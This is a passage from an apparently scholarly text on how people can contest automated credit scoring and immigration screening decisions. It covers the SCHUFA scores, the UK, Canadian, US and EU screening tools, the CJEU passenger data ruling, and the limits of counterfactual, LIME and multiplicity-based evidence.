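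Some people said SCHUFA should not use certain criteria, however well those criteria predict. A man in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Respondents in Kiviat's American survey raised similar objections.

In response, SCHUFA has told consumers that the old and new scores are not directly comparable, so a drop from "excellent" to "good" need not mean that it now considers someone a worse risk. That is a fair point, but it does not help a person if a company treats "good" less favourably. One man reported that the old system raised his rating the day before the new one lowered it. vzbv reports that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch accounts. Part of the difficulty is that data protection rules limit how long SCHUFA may consider ended contracts, so someone who closes an old account can lose its history.

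SCHUFA's replies to individuals were less informative. Some people received only a general explanation of the method. SCHUFA told one man who asked for a review that his score was correct and could not be changed. If "correct" means that SCHUFA added up the points properly, the reply may not have addressed his objection. To defend a criterion such as the age of a card, SCHUFA would need to show how often people with new cards default compared with otherwise similar people with old cards, and whether the difference also holds among young people.

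## Immigration screening, where the category is often withheld

Visa applicants and migrants in detention often do not know that a system has put them in a category, whereas a refused borrower can usually find out which facts counted against her, even if she has to sue. Several of the categories described here became public only because charities kept asking for them.

### Why migrants get less process

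States have wide discretion over whom they admit. The right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover decisions on entry or deportation, and American courts generally refuse to review a consular officer's decision to deny a visa. A first-time applicant also lacks a property interest like the one welfare recipients had in *Goldberg*.

There are also practical obstacles. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that applicants are usually abroad, do not know the country's legal system or language, and struggle to find a lawyer. A European decision may combine data from several national and EU authorities, so it can be hard to trace who made a mistake.

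Most of the tools only sort files, and an officer signs the decision. *When is a decision automated*, an article on migration and asylum, shows that protection under EU law depends on the decision being solely automated. A tool that determines how suspiciously an officer reads a file may fall outside that protection. After the SCHUFA judgment, an applicant could argue that the officer drew strongly on the tool's rating, but she would first have to know the rating existed. Governments can often withhold it under exemptions for security or immigration control.

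### Britain's colour ratings and their successor

Until August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. The tool gave higher risk scores to people with "suspect" nationalities. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, officials scrutinised their applications more intensively and sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them.

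The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, learned of the ratings through a lengthy process of obtaining information (Digital Freedom Fund, 2020). Some nationalities appeared to go into the high-risk group automatically. JCWI went to court in June 2020, arguing that the tool was irrational and that it discriminated in breach of the Equality Act (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020).

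On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. Trendall (2020) notes in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* that this happened without a court decision. The challenge therefore ended the ratings, but no court ruled on whether they were lawful. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the Home Office also admitted having a list of riskier countries but would not name them. Applicants who had already been refused could not find out whether their country was on the list.

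The Home Office has another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that it had been in use since 2019 or 2020, that it covered children as well as adults, and that about 41,000 people were facing removal action. The government defends the tool as a way to help caseworkers decide what to deal with first.

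Privacy International, the campaign group that published *Automating the hostile environment*, spent a year making information requests before it received some documents about IPIC, including manuals and an impact assessment, with parts blacked out. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and access to official information, ruled in one such case that the Home Office could withhold the remaining passages because they concerned immigration controls.

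The manuals describe the system in general, so a migrant cannot learn from them what it recommended about her. EIN, an immigration law information service, quotes a Privacy International lawyer as saying that people in the system have "no way of knowing how the tool has been used in their case". In August 2025 Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO that this left migrants unable to challenge IPIC or a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. As data protection regulator, the ICO therefore has to judge the effects of secrecy that it has partly upheld under information law.

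### Canada's tiers and its spreadsheet

Canada's immigration department began testing models on visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and later used them for all visitor visa applications from abroad. The models apply rules drawn partly from officers' past decisions and sort applications into three tiers. An application in the first tier passes the eligibility check automatically, and an officer then checks only for problems such as a criminal record. Officers assess eligibility themselves for the other two tiers, and the models cannot refuse any application.

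That last safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Suppose two applicants have equally thin evidence that they will go home after their visit. The model puts one in the first tier, where nobody examines her evidence, and the other in the third, where an officer finds the same sort of evidence unconvincing and refuses her. The officer's reasons may be sound, but the second applicant would have got her visa if the model had put her in the first tier.

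The second Canadian tool, Chinook, is a spreadsheet that shows officers many applications at once. According to an official's affidavit in a Federal Court case, *Ocran v. Canada* (2022), officers could set up risk indicators and keywords that flagged matching applications, and could generate standard wording for refusals. They did not keep the working spreadsheets. A refused applicant could get the notes the officer had copied into the main case system, but these might not show that an indicator had flagged her application.

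Canadian courts ask whether a decision is reasonable given its reasons and the evidence. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man who had been refused a work permit objected to the use of the Chinook software. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had helped to assemble the input, but found that an officer had made the decision and upheld it as reasonable. The judge considered the use of such software irrelevant to whether a decision should stand.

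The Federal Court enforces the duty to give reasons. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), it held that a heavy workload does not excuse visa officers from responding to the applicant's evidence. This helps someone who receives a stock paragraph that ignores her bank statements, but not the woman in the third tier, who complains that the officer read her file at all when others escaped scrutiny. She would need her tier, the rule that put her there and figures on comparable applicants to make that argument, and the reasons contain none of these.

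### A risk rating that stopped mattering in New York

Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests and deports migrants, has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain someone until a hearing. The tool rates a person's risk of fleeing and of endangering the public, then recommends detention or release. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* lists family and community ties among the factors the tool considers.

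The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) suspected that ICE's New York City office had stopped releasing people. NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* recounts that the group asked for the data and had to sue to get it. According to Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), the share of people released fell from between 30 and 40 percent in 2013–2014 to 1 or 2 percent in 2018–2019. Robertson reported in The Verge that the lawsuit claimed ICE had changed the algorithm in 2015 and 2017 so that it could no longer recommend release, even for people who posed no threat.

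People rated low risk lost almost as much of their chance of release as everyone else. Daily Kos' *ICE's New York City office forced to stop secretive no-release policy* reports that, according to the lawsuit, ICE released 47 percent of them before June 2017 and 4 percent afterwards. The tool had already put them in its most favourable category, so better evidence of their family ties could not have improved their rating. They needed to dispute the rule that linked the category to a recommendation, but each of them had only her own file.

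The data on everyone made that possible. ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit* reports that in 2020 a federal judge ordered the office to end the policy and assess people individually. A 2022 settlement guaranteed a fair assessment to everyone it covered. The practice returned anyway. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) records a detention rate of 99.8 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. The lawyers went back to court in March 2025, and The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that they won an order extending the monitoring until ICE complies. The settlement had guaranteed each person an assessment, but only figures on the whole group showed that the assessments made no difference.

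At least one newer American tool uses a category learned from data. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory of its AI systems lists the Hurricane Score, a machine-learning model that rates from 1 to 5 how likely a person in ICE's monitoring programme is to abscond. Officers consider the score when they decide how closely to supervise someone. A person who has to wear an ankle monitor can learn from the inventory that the score exists, but not what her own score was or what raised it.

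In March 2025 the news outlet Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search for foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, and was revoking their visas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling was about the policy, so it did not settle how a student could show that software had misread her posts.

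Other current systems match records. Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database* reports that the court let the administration reinstate an upgraded database for checking citizenship before the 2026 midterm elections. If an old record lists a naturalised citizen as foreign, she can prove the mistake with her passport, as long as she hears about it in time.

### The EU judgment on self-learning criteria

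The CJEU gave the fullest judicial account of how secrecy and machine-learned criteria affect a legal challenge in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned the EU's passenger name record directive, which requires airlines to send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", profiles meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals among people the police do not yet know. A member of staff must review every hit before the unit passes it on.

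A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law that put the directive into effect. The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. It accepted that the software made many mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers had rejected at least five out of six hits.

The judges gave two reasons against machine learning. First, criteria are not pre-determined, as the wording requires, if a system can change them or their weights "without human intervention or review". Second, if the system is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why the program produced a hit. The reviewer then has nothing to check the hit against, and the passenger may lose her right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, particularly if she wants to argue that the result was discriminatory.

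The two reasons do not cover the same systems. Rotterdam's fraud model, for example, did not change between yearly retrainings. If officials had reviewed each new version, the first reason might not have ruled out a model like that. The second still could have, because a model with 500 decision trees is hard to explain. A government will prefer to read the judgment as banning only systems that rewrite themselves. That reading fits the judges' definition better, but it leaves the passenger with the problem the judges described. Article 47 is therefore the stronger argument against an opaque model that has stopped learning, and the government's best answer would be an explanation good enough to let a reviewer reject a bad hit.

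The judgment also sets conditions for criteria that people write themselves:

- They may not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, even if the wording is neutral.
- They must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones.
- Staff must have objective standards for reviewing hits, and authorities must give preference to the result of that review over the software's.
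- The unit must document its processing and revise the criteria regularly to reduce false hits.

A system can consider exonerating circumstances only if they are in the data, and a flight booking contains very little about anyone's life.

The CJEU then divided disclosure into two stages. While the authorities are still handling the case, they do not have to show the person the criteria or the program, but she must be able to understand how these work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. She must be able to examine the same material unless there is a threat to state security, which is an important exception in a system built to find terrorists.

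### The screening rules for visa-free travellers

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who do not need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, to get permission online before they travel. Software will check each application against databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the system will grant permission automatically. If there is a match, officials in a member state will decide, and they may not refuse applicants solely because they matched a screening rule.

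The regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* describes the rules as "an algorithm enabling profiling". The rules are used to identify risks related to security, illegal immigration and epidemics. Staff at the EU border agency Frontex will set risk indicators using one or more of the following: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. They may not base an indicator on sex or age alone, or on information that reveals characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

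These groups fall between a category learned from data and a rule devised by a person. Officials will write down the indicators but derive them from statistics, including correlations between answers on the form and later overstaying. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, quotes the European Commission as explaining that the analysis should produce "sets of characteristics of specific groups of travellers".

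Small groups make this risky. With five age ranges, two sexes, four levels of education and ten types of job, travellers of a single nationality fall into

5 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 400 groups,

before anyone considers cities. Suppose each group has 50 travellers and everyone is equally likely to overstay, with a probability of 2 percent. A group would then have one overstayer on average. But the chance that a given group has three or more is about 7.8 percent, so around 31 of the 400 groups would show at least three times the normal rate through luck alone. A traveller in one of them could see the indicator, agree that it described her and still not know that it was baseless. She would need the size of the group and the figures from another year.

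The feedback loop in the Dutch childcare model could recur here, because the regulation lets officials use abnormal ETIAS refusal rates as evidence of risk. Suppose two groups of 10,000 applicants each include 100 people whom an official would refuse after reading the file, and an indicator covers only the first group. Officials read the first group's files and refuse 100 people, while the software approves everyone in the second group. The refusal rates are 1 percent and zero, which seems to confirm the indicator. Overstay figures are a better check because border records capture overstays whether or not an indicator applied.

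An advisory board on fundamental rights has warned that nationality and place of residence can stand in for ethnic origin. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* (2026) reports that the board's example was Detroit, where about 80 percent of residents are Black. An indicator that names the city would mostly affect Black travellers without mentioning race.

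The passenger data judgment does not automatically apply to ETIAS. Its first argument depended on the word "pre-determined" in a different law, which covered only terrorism and serious crime. FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19* shows that the judges barred member states from setting up such a system for transport within the EU to combat illegal immigration, which is one of the declared purposes of ETIAS. The argument from Article 47 applies much more easily, since the Charter binds the EU whenever it acts. Statewatch makes the same connection, because the EU agency developing the system has said that it may use AI. If software found the indicators and staff merely approved them, a refused traveller could argue that nobody could tell her why her group counted as a risk.

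No court has decided this yet. The Ligue des droits humains raised it in Belgium, arguing that the screening rules involve AI and that applicants might be unable to learn the criteria. In *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), Belgium's Cour constitutionnelle replied that it had no power to review the EU regulation's screening provision directly. It sent a question to the CJEU, but according to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice, *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026), the question is only whether the regulation defines "security risk" precisely enough. A ruling against the definition would affect the screening rules, which look for that risk, but it would not have to address whether the rules should be disclosed.

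Travellers cannot bring test cases either, because ETIAS has not started. The launch was due in the last quarter of 2026, but Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it indefinitely. In mid-October there was still no launch date and no way to apply, according to Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026). Because of the delay, ETIAS may miss a grace period under the AI Act. Statewatch explains that EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027 do not have to comply with the Act's oversight rules until at least the end of 2030.

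Once the system is running, a refused traveller will be able to appeal in the member state that refused her. In Belgium, she can ask the tribunal for immigration cases to annul the decision. Karaiskou and Vavoula conclude that the remedies look complete on paper but are insufficient. The notice of refusal has to state the legal ground, such as an illegal immigration risk, but that ground doesn't show which group she was in.

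### Whether disclosure teaches evasion

EIN reports that when the Home Office refuses information requests about its AI systems, it says people would learn to get around the criteria. The Dutch government gave much the same reason for SyRI.

The argument that secrecy prevents evasion is stronger for some criteria than for others. ETIAS applicants will type in their own job and education, so someone who knew that unemployed people got extra scrutiny could claim to be a student. Nationality and age, however, are in the passport. A smuggling network might recruit people with different passports, but an ordinary applicant cannot change hers, so preventing evasion was a poor reason to hide the streaming tool's list of countries from her. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* gives the ETIAS fee as €20, and a network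 with enough travellers could infer the criteria by submitting varied applications and comparing the results, while an honest person who applies once is the least likely to learn them.

Governments can disclose part of the case in several ways. Suppose officials refuse Dana, a 29-year-old waiter from Detroit, after she matches an indicator for people of her age, city and type of job.

They could give Dana a summary. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds, the CJEU held that the person must at least be told the essence of the grounds. If Dana learned that she had been flagged as a possible overstayer because of her job and city, she could send her lease and a letter from her employer. But the summary would not let her show that the indicator was based on data from a handful of travellers, or that it mostly affected Black applicants.

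Britain and Canada both use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue on the person's behalf. After seeing it, they generally may not discuss the case with that person without permission. If Dana's secret file recorded an earlier overstay, her advocate might not know that she had been in hospital at the time. Dana, the only one who could explain the overstay, would not know that it had come up and so could not dispute it.

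Independent auditors can examine the whole system. They could compare how often the indicator flags different groups, as the auditors of the Dutch student grants did, and get it withdrawn. In the passenger data case, the CJEU required that data protection officers and supervisors have this kind of access. But an audit does not reopen Dana's refusal and may come years after it. She could use the findings to dispute her own placement only if the auditors published them and a court let her rely on them.

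Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires them to publish an impact assessment before using an automated system. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects, and their answers determine an impact level from 1 to 4. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and more human involvement. The department must also explain its decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge those decisions. Canadian applicants know that the visa tiers exist because of these assessments, while British applicants did not know about the colour ratings before Foxglove started asking about them.

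An assessment describes the system as a whole, so an applicant can use it to dispute the choice of data or the lack of testing, but not to learn which tier she was in or which rule put her there. The directive also exempts national security systems and covers only tools that make an administrative decision or support the person making one. The immigration department maintains that Chinook makes no decisions and contains no AI. If that places Chinook outside the directive, an applicant whose file was marked by an indicator has no assessment to read, and no record of the mark remains once the officer has discarded the spreadsheet.

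## Finding evidence that can overturn a decision

An applicant who knows what counted against her still has to show that the decision was wrong. Institutions often explain automated decisions with methods that vary a person's details and record how the model's output changes. Researchers have long recommended these methods to people who want to contest a decision, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such explanations are too weak for this purpose and propose three other kinds of evidence.

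### Three ways of explaining a refusal

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and Anchors do not require access to a model's internal representations, unlike the concept-based explanations described earlier. Freiesleben and colleagues applied all three to a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. Software searches for the set of facts closest to the applicant's own that produces the opposite decision. In the German data, the model would have approved one refused application if the requested amount had been 1,382 instead of 1,344.

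LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one, collects the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the recorded facts, and the sign of each weight shows whether a higher value for that fact raises or lowers the score of similar people. For the same application, the requested amount had a weight of about +0.06, so asking for more money improved the score.

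An Anchor is a short rule that determines the decision for nearly all similar applicants who satisfy it, whatever their other details. One Anchor in the German data covered people with certain kinds of checking account who wanted a loan lasting more than 31 months. The model refused all 83 such people in the training data.

It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. The result came from a decision tree that the researchers had let grow without limit. The tree classified about 68 percent of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for about 70 percent. That is a good reason not to use the model at all, but this applicant might still have been a bad risk.

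### Errors near the case and errors in it

Such explanations are persuasive because they clash with rules of thumb. Nearly identical people should get the same decision. Asking for less should not hurt an applicant. Large savings may be reason enough to approve a long loan. Freiesleben and colleagues assume in the applicant's favour that the rule of thumb is correct, and then work out what the clash proves. They distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and evidence.)

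| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Overruling evidence comes closest |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender refused someone whose true facts justified approval | Wrong recorded facts, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual or an Anchor that clashes with a correct rule of thumb |
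| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for her or someone similar, though every decision may be right | A LIME weight that clashes with a correct rule of thumb |

They prove that the explanations reach only the two lower levels, and one of their counterexamples shows why. A lender knows a single number x between 0 and 1 about each applicant, and the true probability of repayment happens to equal x. The lender should approve everyone above 0.5. But its model estimates the probability as 2x for applicants below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the lender refuses her. At 0.26, her estimate would have been 0.52 and she would have got the loan. She correctly objects that people at 0.20 and 0.26 are too alike to be treated so differently. But the lender should refuse both, so the mistake she has found is that it approves applicants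 at 0.26.

Another applicant, at 0.76, has an estimate of 0.48, so the lender refuses her too. At 0.74, her estimate would have been 0.52. She can make the same complaint, but in her case the lender should have approved her at either value. Neither applicant can tell from the explanation which situation she is in.

Any threshold separates some nearly identical people, so the rule of thumb, which implies that exactly one decision in each pair is wrong, cannot be correct for every pair. Such a pair may therefore not be enough to start a review. This matters legally because under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a company may have to provide only a counterfactual, which can leave the customer without grounds for reversing the decision.

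### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Suppose Rosa applies for a loan. As before, x stands for her true facts and x′ for those on file; y is now 1 if she would repay the loan. The model's estimate of the probability that she will repay is q(x′) = 0.58. The lender approves only applicants above 0.62, so it refuses her.

The lender could have used different settings, random starting values or samples of past borrowers to build many other models that are equally accurate overall but decide some cases differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defined this as predictive multiplicity and argued that institutions should report it, as they report error rates, so that people can challenge decisions.

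Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and 13 refuse Rosa while 7 approve her. If her facts justify approval, 13 of the models are wrong. If they justify refusal, 7 are wrong. At least 7 in 20 are therefore wrong either way. With n₀ refusals and n₁ approvals, the estimated lower bound on the chance that a randomly chosen model decides wrongly about her is

min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁) = 7 / 20 = 0.35.

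Her file may also be wrong. It gives her monthly income as €1,900, but her payslips show €2,400. To find out whether this matters she needs what-if access, which is a right to run the model on corrected or alternative inputs and see the result. With the right income, her estimate rises to 0.66:

q(x′) = 0.58 < 0.62 < q(x) = 0.66.

The lender should have approved her under its own rule. It could defend the refusal only by disputing the payslips or doubting a model that it applies to everyone else. If the estimate had risen only to 0.60, the correction would not have been enough to overturn the decision, and she would have known to look for other evidence.

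The correction also casts doubt on the figure of 0.35, because the 20 models had used the wrong income. The lender should correct the file before counting how many models disagree.

Now suppose instead that the payslips had matched the file and the estimate had stayed at 0.58. Rosa also has a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The model has no input for future jobs, so no correction or query can bring the contract in. If E stands for this additional fact, it is overruling evidence when

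P(y = 1 | x) ≤ 0.62 but P(y = 1 | x, E) > 0.62.

Freiesleben and colleagues base this kind of challenge on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their beliefs on everything they know. They also offer a proof that a lender with ideal models makes no more mistakes on average when it considers additional facts. This is true if the lender approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, but not always if the threshold is 0.62. Suppose 100 applicants seem to have a 0.65 chance of repaying, and a new fact shows that 50 of them have a 0.60 chance and the rest 0.70. The lender now refuses the 50 with the lower chance and makes 45 mistakes instead of 35. It is still better off by its own standard, because a threshold of 0.62 implies that a bad loan is about 1.6 times as serious as a lost good customer. The principle therefore still holds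 if mistakes are weighted by how serious they are, not just counted.

Nobody has a model that includes the contract, so Rosa has to argue that it makes enough difference, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. A reviewer can still work out how much difference is enough. Rosa's odds of repaying are 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63. By Bayes' rule, the contract changes the decision if, among people with the same file, such contracts are more than 1.63 / 1.38 = 1.18 times as common among those who repay as among those who default. It is easy to believe that a contract for a better-paid job meets this condition. An applicant with a 0.30 probability of repaying would need evidence 3.8 times as common among those who repay.

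### How often good models disagree

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counts the people whose decision at least one comparably accurate model would reverse. A model counted as comparably accurate if its error was at most 1 percent greater than a reference model's. These people made up 12.8 percent of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit and 48.5 percent of 200 German loan applicants. When the models also had to pass further tests of accuracy and of how they treated different groups, the figures fell to 9.3 and 35.0 percent. The figures include people whose approval would become a refusal.

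However, finding one model that disagrees is weak evidence. The researchers had 56 acceptable models for the home-equity data, and if only one had approved a refused applicant, the lower bound in her case would be about 0.02. The share of models that disagree is more informative. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) measured this share on nine credit datasets, using a looser definition of "equally good". On average, 6.2 percent of the alternative models disagreed with the best one about people with the more common outcome, and 13.8 percent disagreed about people with the rarer outcome, which in credit data is usually default. The models almost never disagreed when they were over 90 percent confident, but 50 to 80 percent of them disagreed with the best model about people close to the threshold.

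Competing models can give the same person different probabilities even when they lead to the same decision. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) proposed reporting a "viable prediction range", the lowest and highest probabilities that the competing models give a person. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) cites results for three datasets in which risk scores varied by more than 10 percent for at least 82 percent of the cases. If Rosa's range were 0.45 to 0.75, a letter that gave only the figure 0.58 would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

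The figure of 0.35 is imprecise. If the 20 models are a random sample, the true share that would approve Rosa could plausibly be between 15 and 59 percent. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) use the same formula, which they call the conflict ratio, and examine how many models it requires. They created artificial data in which the outcome was a coin toss for half the people. Training 200 models, each on a different random sample of the data, revealed most of this uncertainty. Training 10,000 models on identical data revealed much less, because models trained on the same cases tend to agree. A lender that varied only the models' settings could therefore report that its models agree about Rosa, even though models trained on different samples of borrowers would disagree.

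All the lending figures come from credit data, but a benefits agency could measure the same thing by retraining its model a few hundred times, and in the EU it might have to. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons", and they suggest using the conflict ratio to do this. But the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a developer could argue that figures for each group are enough.

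### What the argument takes for granted

The lower bound of 0.35 describes how unreliable this way of building models is for someone like Rosa. It does not mean that her refusal has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong. The correct decision about her does not depend on the model, so the 13 refusals are either all right or all wrong. The lender could even argue that the 13 to 7 vote supports the refusal.

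Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement as evidence that can justify a reversal, but disagreement alone is a better reason for a review. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that institutions involve a human in decisions where conflict is high. Automatically approving everyone in Rosa's position would also be risky, because Cavus found more disagreement about people with the rarer outcome, which in most of these datasets is default.

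The bound also assumes that the lender's model is a random draw from equally good ones. But lenders choose their models, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the argument fails if a lender has good reason to think its own model superior. For example, it may have chosen the model that is easiest for people to read or that treats groups most equally. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* reports a point by Black and colleagues that helps the applicant. Under American credit law, lenders are expected to justify refusals, and it is harder to justify using a model that refuses someone if an equally accurate one would approve her. The applicant could reasonably ask what reason the lender had for preferring its model when it chose it.

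The timing matters because either side could choose a model with the dispute in mind. Chou and colleagues show that a motivated party can often find an acceptable model that gives the answer it wants about a particular person. They recommend keeping the version that made the decision, and this is a further reason to do so. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the comparison models should be selected at random, without regard to the applicant's details. The same precaution would stop Rosa's own expert from searching for a model that approves her.

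Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right either. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a method that gives up some accuracy to reduce disagreement between models. If the lender used it and all 20 models refused Rosa, she would lose her argument even though nobody had learned anything new about her. Models can also agree because they share a mistake. In Rotterdam, retrained models would all have learned from a label that treated late paperwork as fraud, so they might have agreed about Pepita Ceelie for the same bad reason.

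All three kinds of evidence challenge a decision by the institution's own standards. Rosa can use them to argue that she meets the threshold of 0.62, but not that 0.62 is too strict or that the lender should not consider her address. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want the correct answer, though they acknowledge that the institution has other interests in many real disputes.

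It is uncertain whether Rosa could demand this evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably covers all of it. The right to express one's point of view fits the job contract well, and what-if access could count as an explanation. The court in Bayreuth ordered something similar when it told SCHUFA to state what a woman's score would have been without each entry. The claim to see how many models disagree is weaker, at least in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held in October 2026 that the GDPR gives nobody a right to know whether a scoring model is scientifically sound.

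### What counterfactuals reveal about discrimination

Huang and Grote find counterfactual explanations more useful for challenging a decision as discriminatory than as inaccurate. If a model rejected a woman but would have approved her had she been a man, with everything else the same, then her gender affected the decision. She can show this without knowing what the correct decision was, so the objection that the error may lie in a neighbouring case does not apply.

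Huang and Grote also argue that the change need not be the smallest one that would have altered the decision. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had one more year's experience, or if he were white. An employer that tells him only about the experience is telling the truth, but he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about his race. Sometimes the counterfactual is only part of the case. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Even if a better result would have got him an interview, he also had to show that his condition explained his result and had little to do with the work.

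Counterfactuals are less useful for the other errors that Huang and Grote consider, such as the mistake in Aisha's bank record and the medical condition that made Yaojun an exception.

Ruling out discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because traits can matter in combination. An applicant might fail as a white woman and as a Black man but succeed as a white man. With n yes-or-no traits, there are

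2ⁿ − 1

combinations to change, which is 3 for two traits, 15 for four and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote treat this growth as a serious cost. It is a greater obstacle for a person with a few queries than for a lender, whose computers could run 1,023 versions of an application quickly. The lender could therefore test the legally protected traits itself and disclose every combination that changes the result.

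No one can run such a test on a trait that isn't an input to the model, like ethnicity in Rotterdam. Finding that kind of discrimination requires comparing groups.

### Explanations that serve the institution

Many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, so whoever selects them can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who propose giving people the explanation that best shows why the decision was made. Huang and Grote think this is not enough. An applicant has grounds to contest a refusal if race was enough to change the outcome, even if it was not the main reason.

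The institution may also have a commercial motive to favor some explanations over others. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) discusses advertisements linked to explanations and gives the example of a job applicant who learns that knowing Python would have improved his chances. A company that sells programming courses might pay to advertise beside that explanation, but it would have no reason to pay if the explanation were his age.

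Developers can also build models that produce misleading explanations. A 2020 paper by Slack and colleagues, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a biased model can have harmless-looking LIME explanations, because LIME tests the model on invented applicants, which the model can treat differently from real ones. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed a similar problem with counterfactuals. An auditor should therefore compare the explanations with the model's decisions on real past cases.

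### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose the counterfactuals. She could query the model a limited number of times, as Ceelie did when the journalists gave her a working copy of Rotterdam's model. She could test the explanations she thought most likely, or spread her queries over different subjects, such as her finances and her personal characteristics. A lender could then no longer hide the effect of her gender by telling her about her income.

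People may not know which facts about themselves are relevant, just as a patient with a headache may not think to mention a change in diet. Huang and Grote would therefore give people access to case workers who have legal, statistical and subject knowledge. A case worker who had seen earlier disputes might have told Yaojun to ask about his medical conditions. Huang and Grote admit that this is expensive and don't claim it is the only acceptable arrangement.

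They also accept that queries can expose a model to copying and reveal sensitive information about other people. The risk of copying depends on the model. A score that adds up 20 weighted facts contains at most 21 unknown numbers, including the starting value, so 21 exact answers to well-chosen queries would reveal the formula. A model with 500 decision trees would take far more queries to copy. The lender could make copying harder by answering only "approve" or "refuse", but then Rosa would not learn that correcting her income had changed her score from 0.58 to 0.66. Limiting each person's queries would not stop people from pooling their answers.

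People who understand a model may also change their details to suit it without becoming any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to do this, which could increase inequality. As with the immigration criteria, the risk depends on whether people can change the detail. A lender could therefore freely answer queries about Rosa's age or the income on her payslips, but limit queries about details that applicants can change at will, such as the amount they ask for.

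## Holding the review and correcting what was wrong

Rosa's payslips and job contract cannot help her until someone with the power to reverse the refusal reads them. That person also has to work out what needs to change. Correcting an income figure, removing a label from one applicant and fixing the model are separate tasks, and an institution can do one without doing the others.

### The stages of a review

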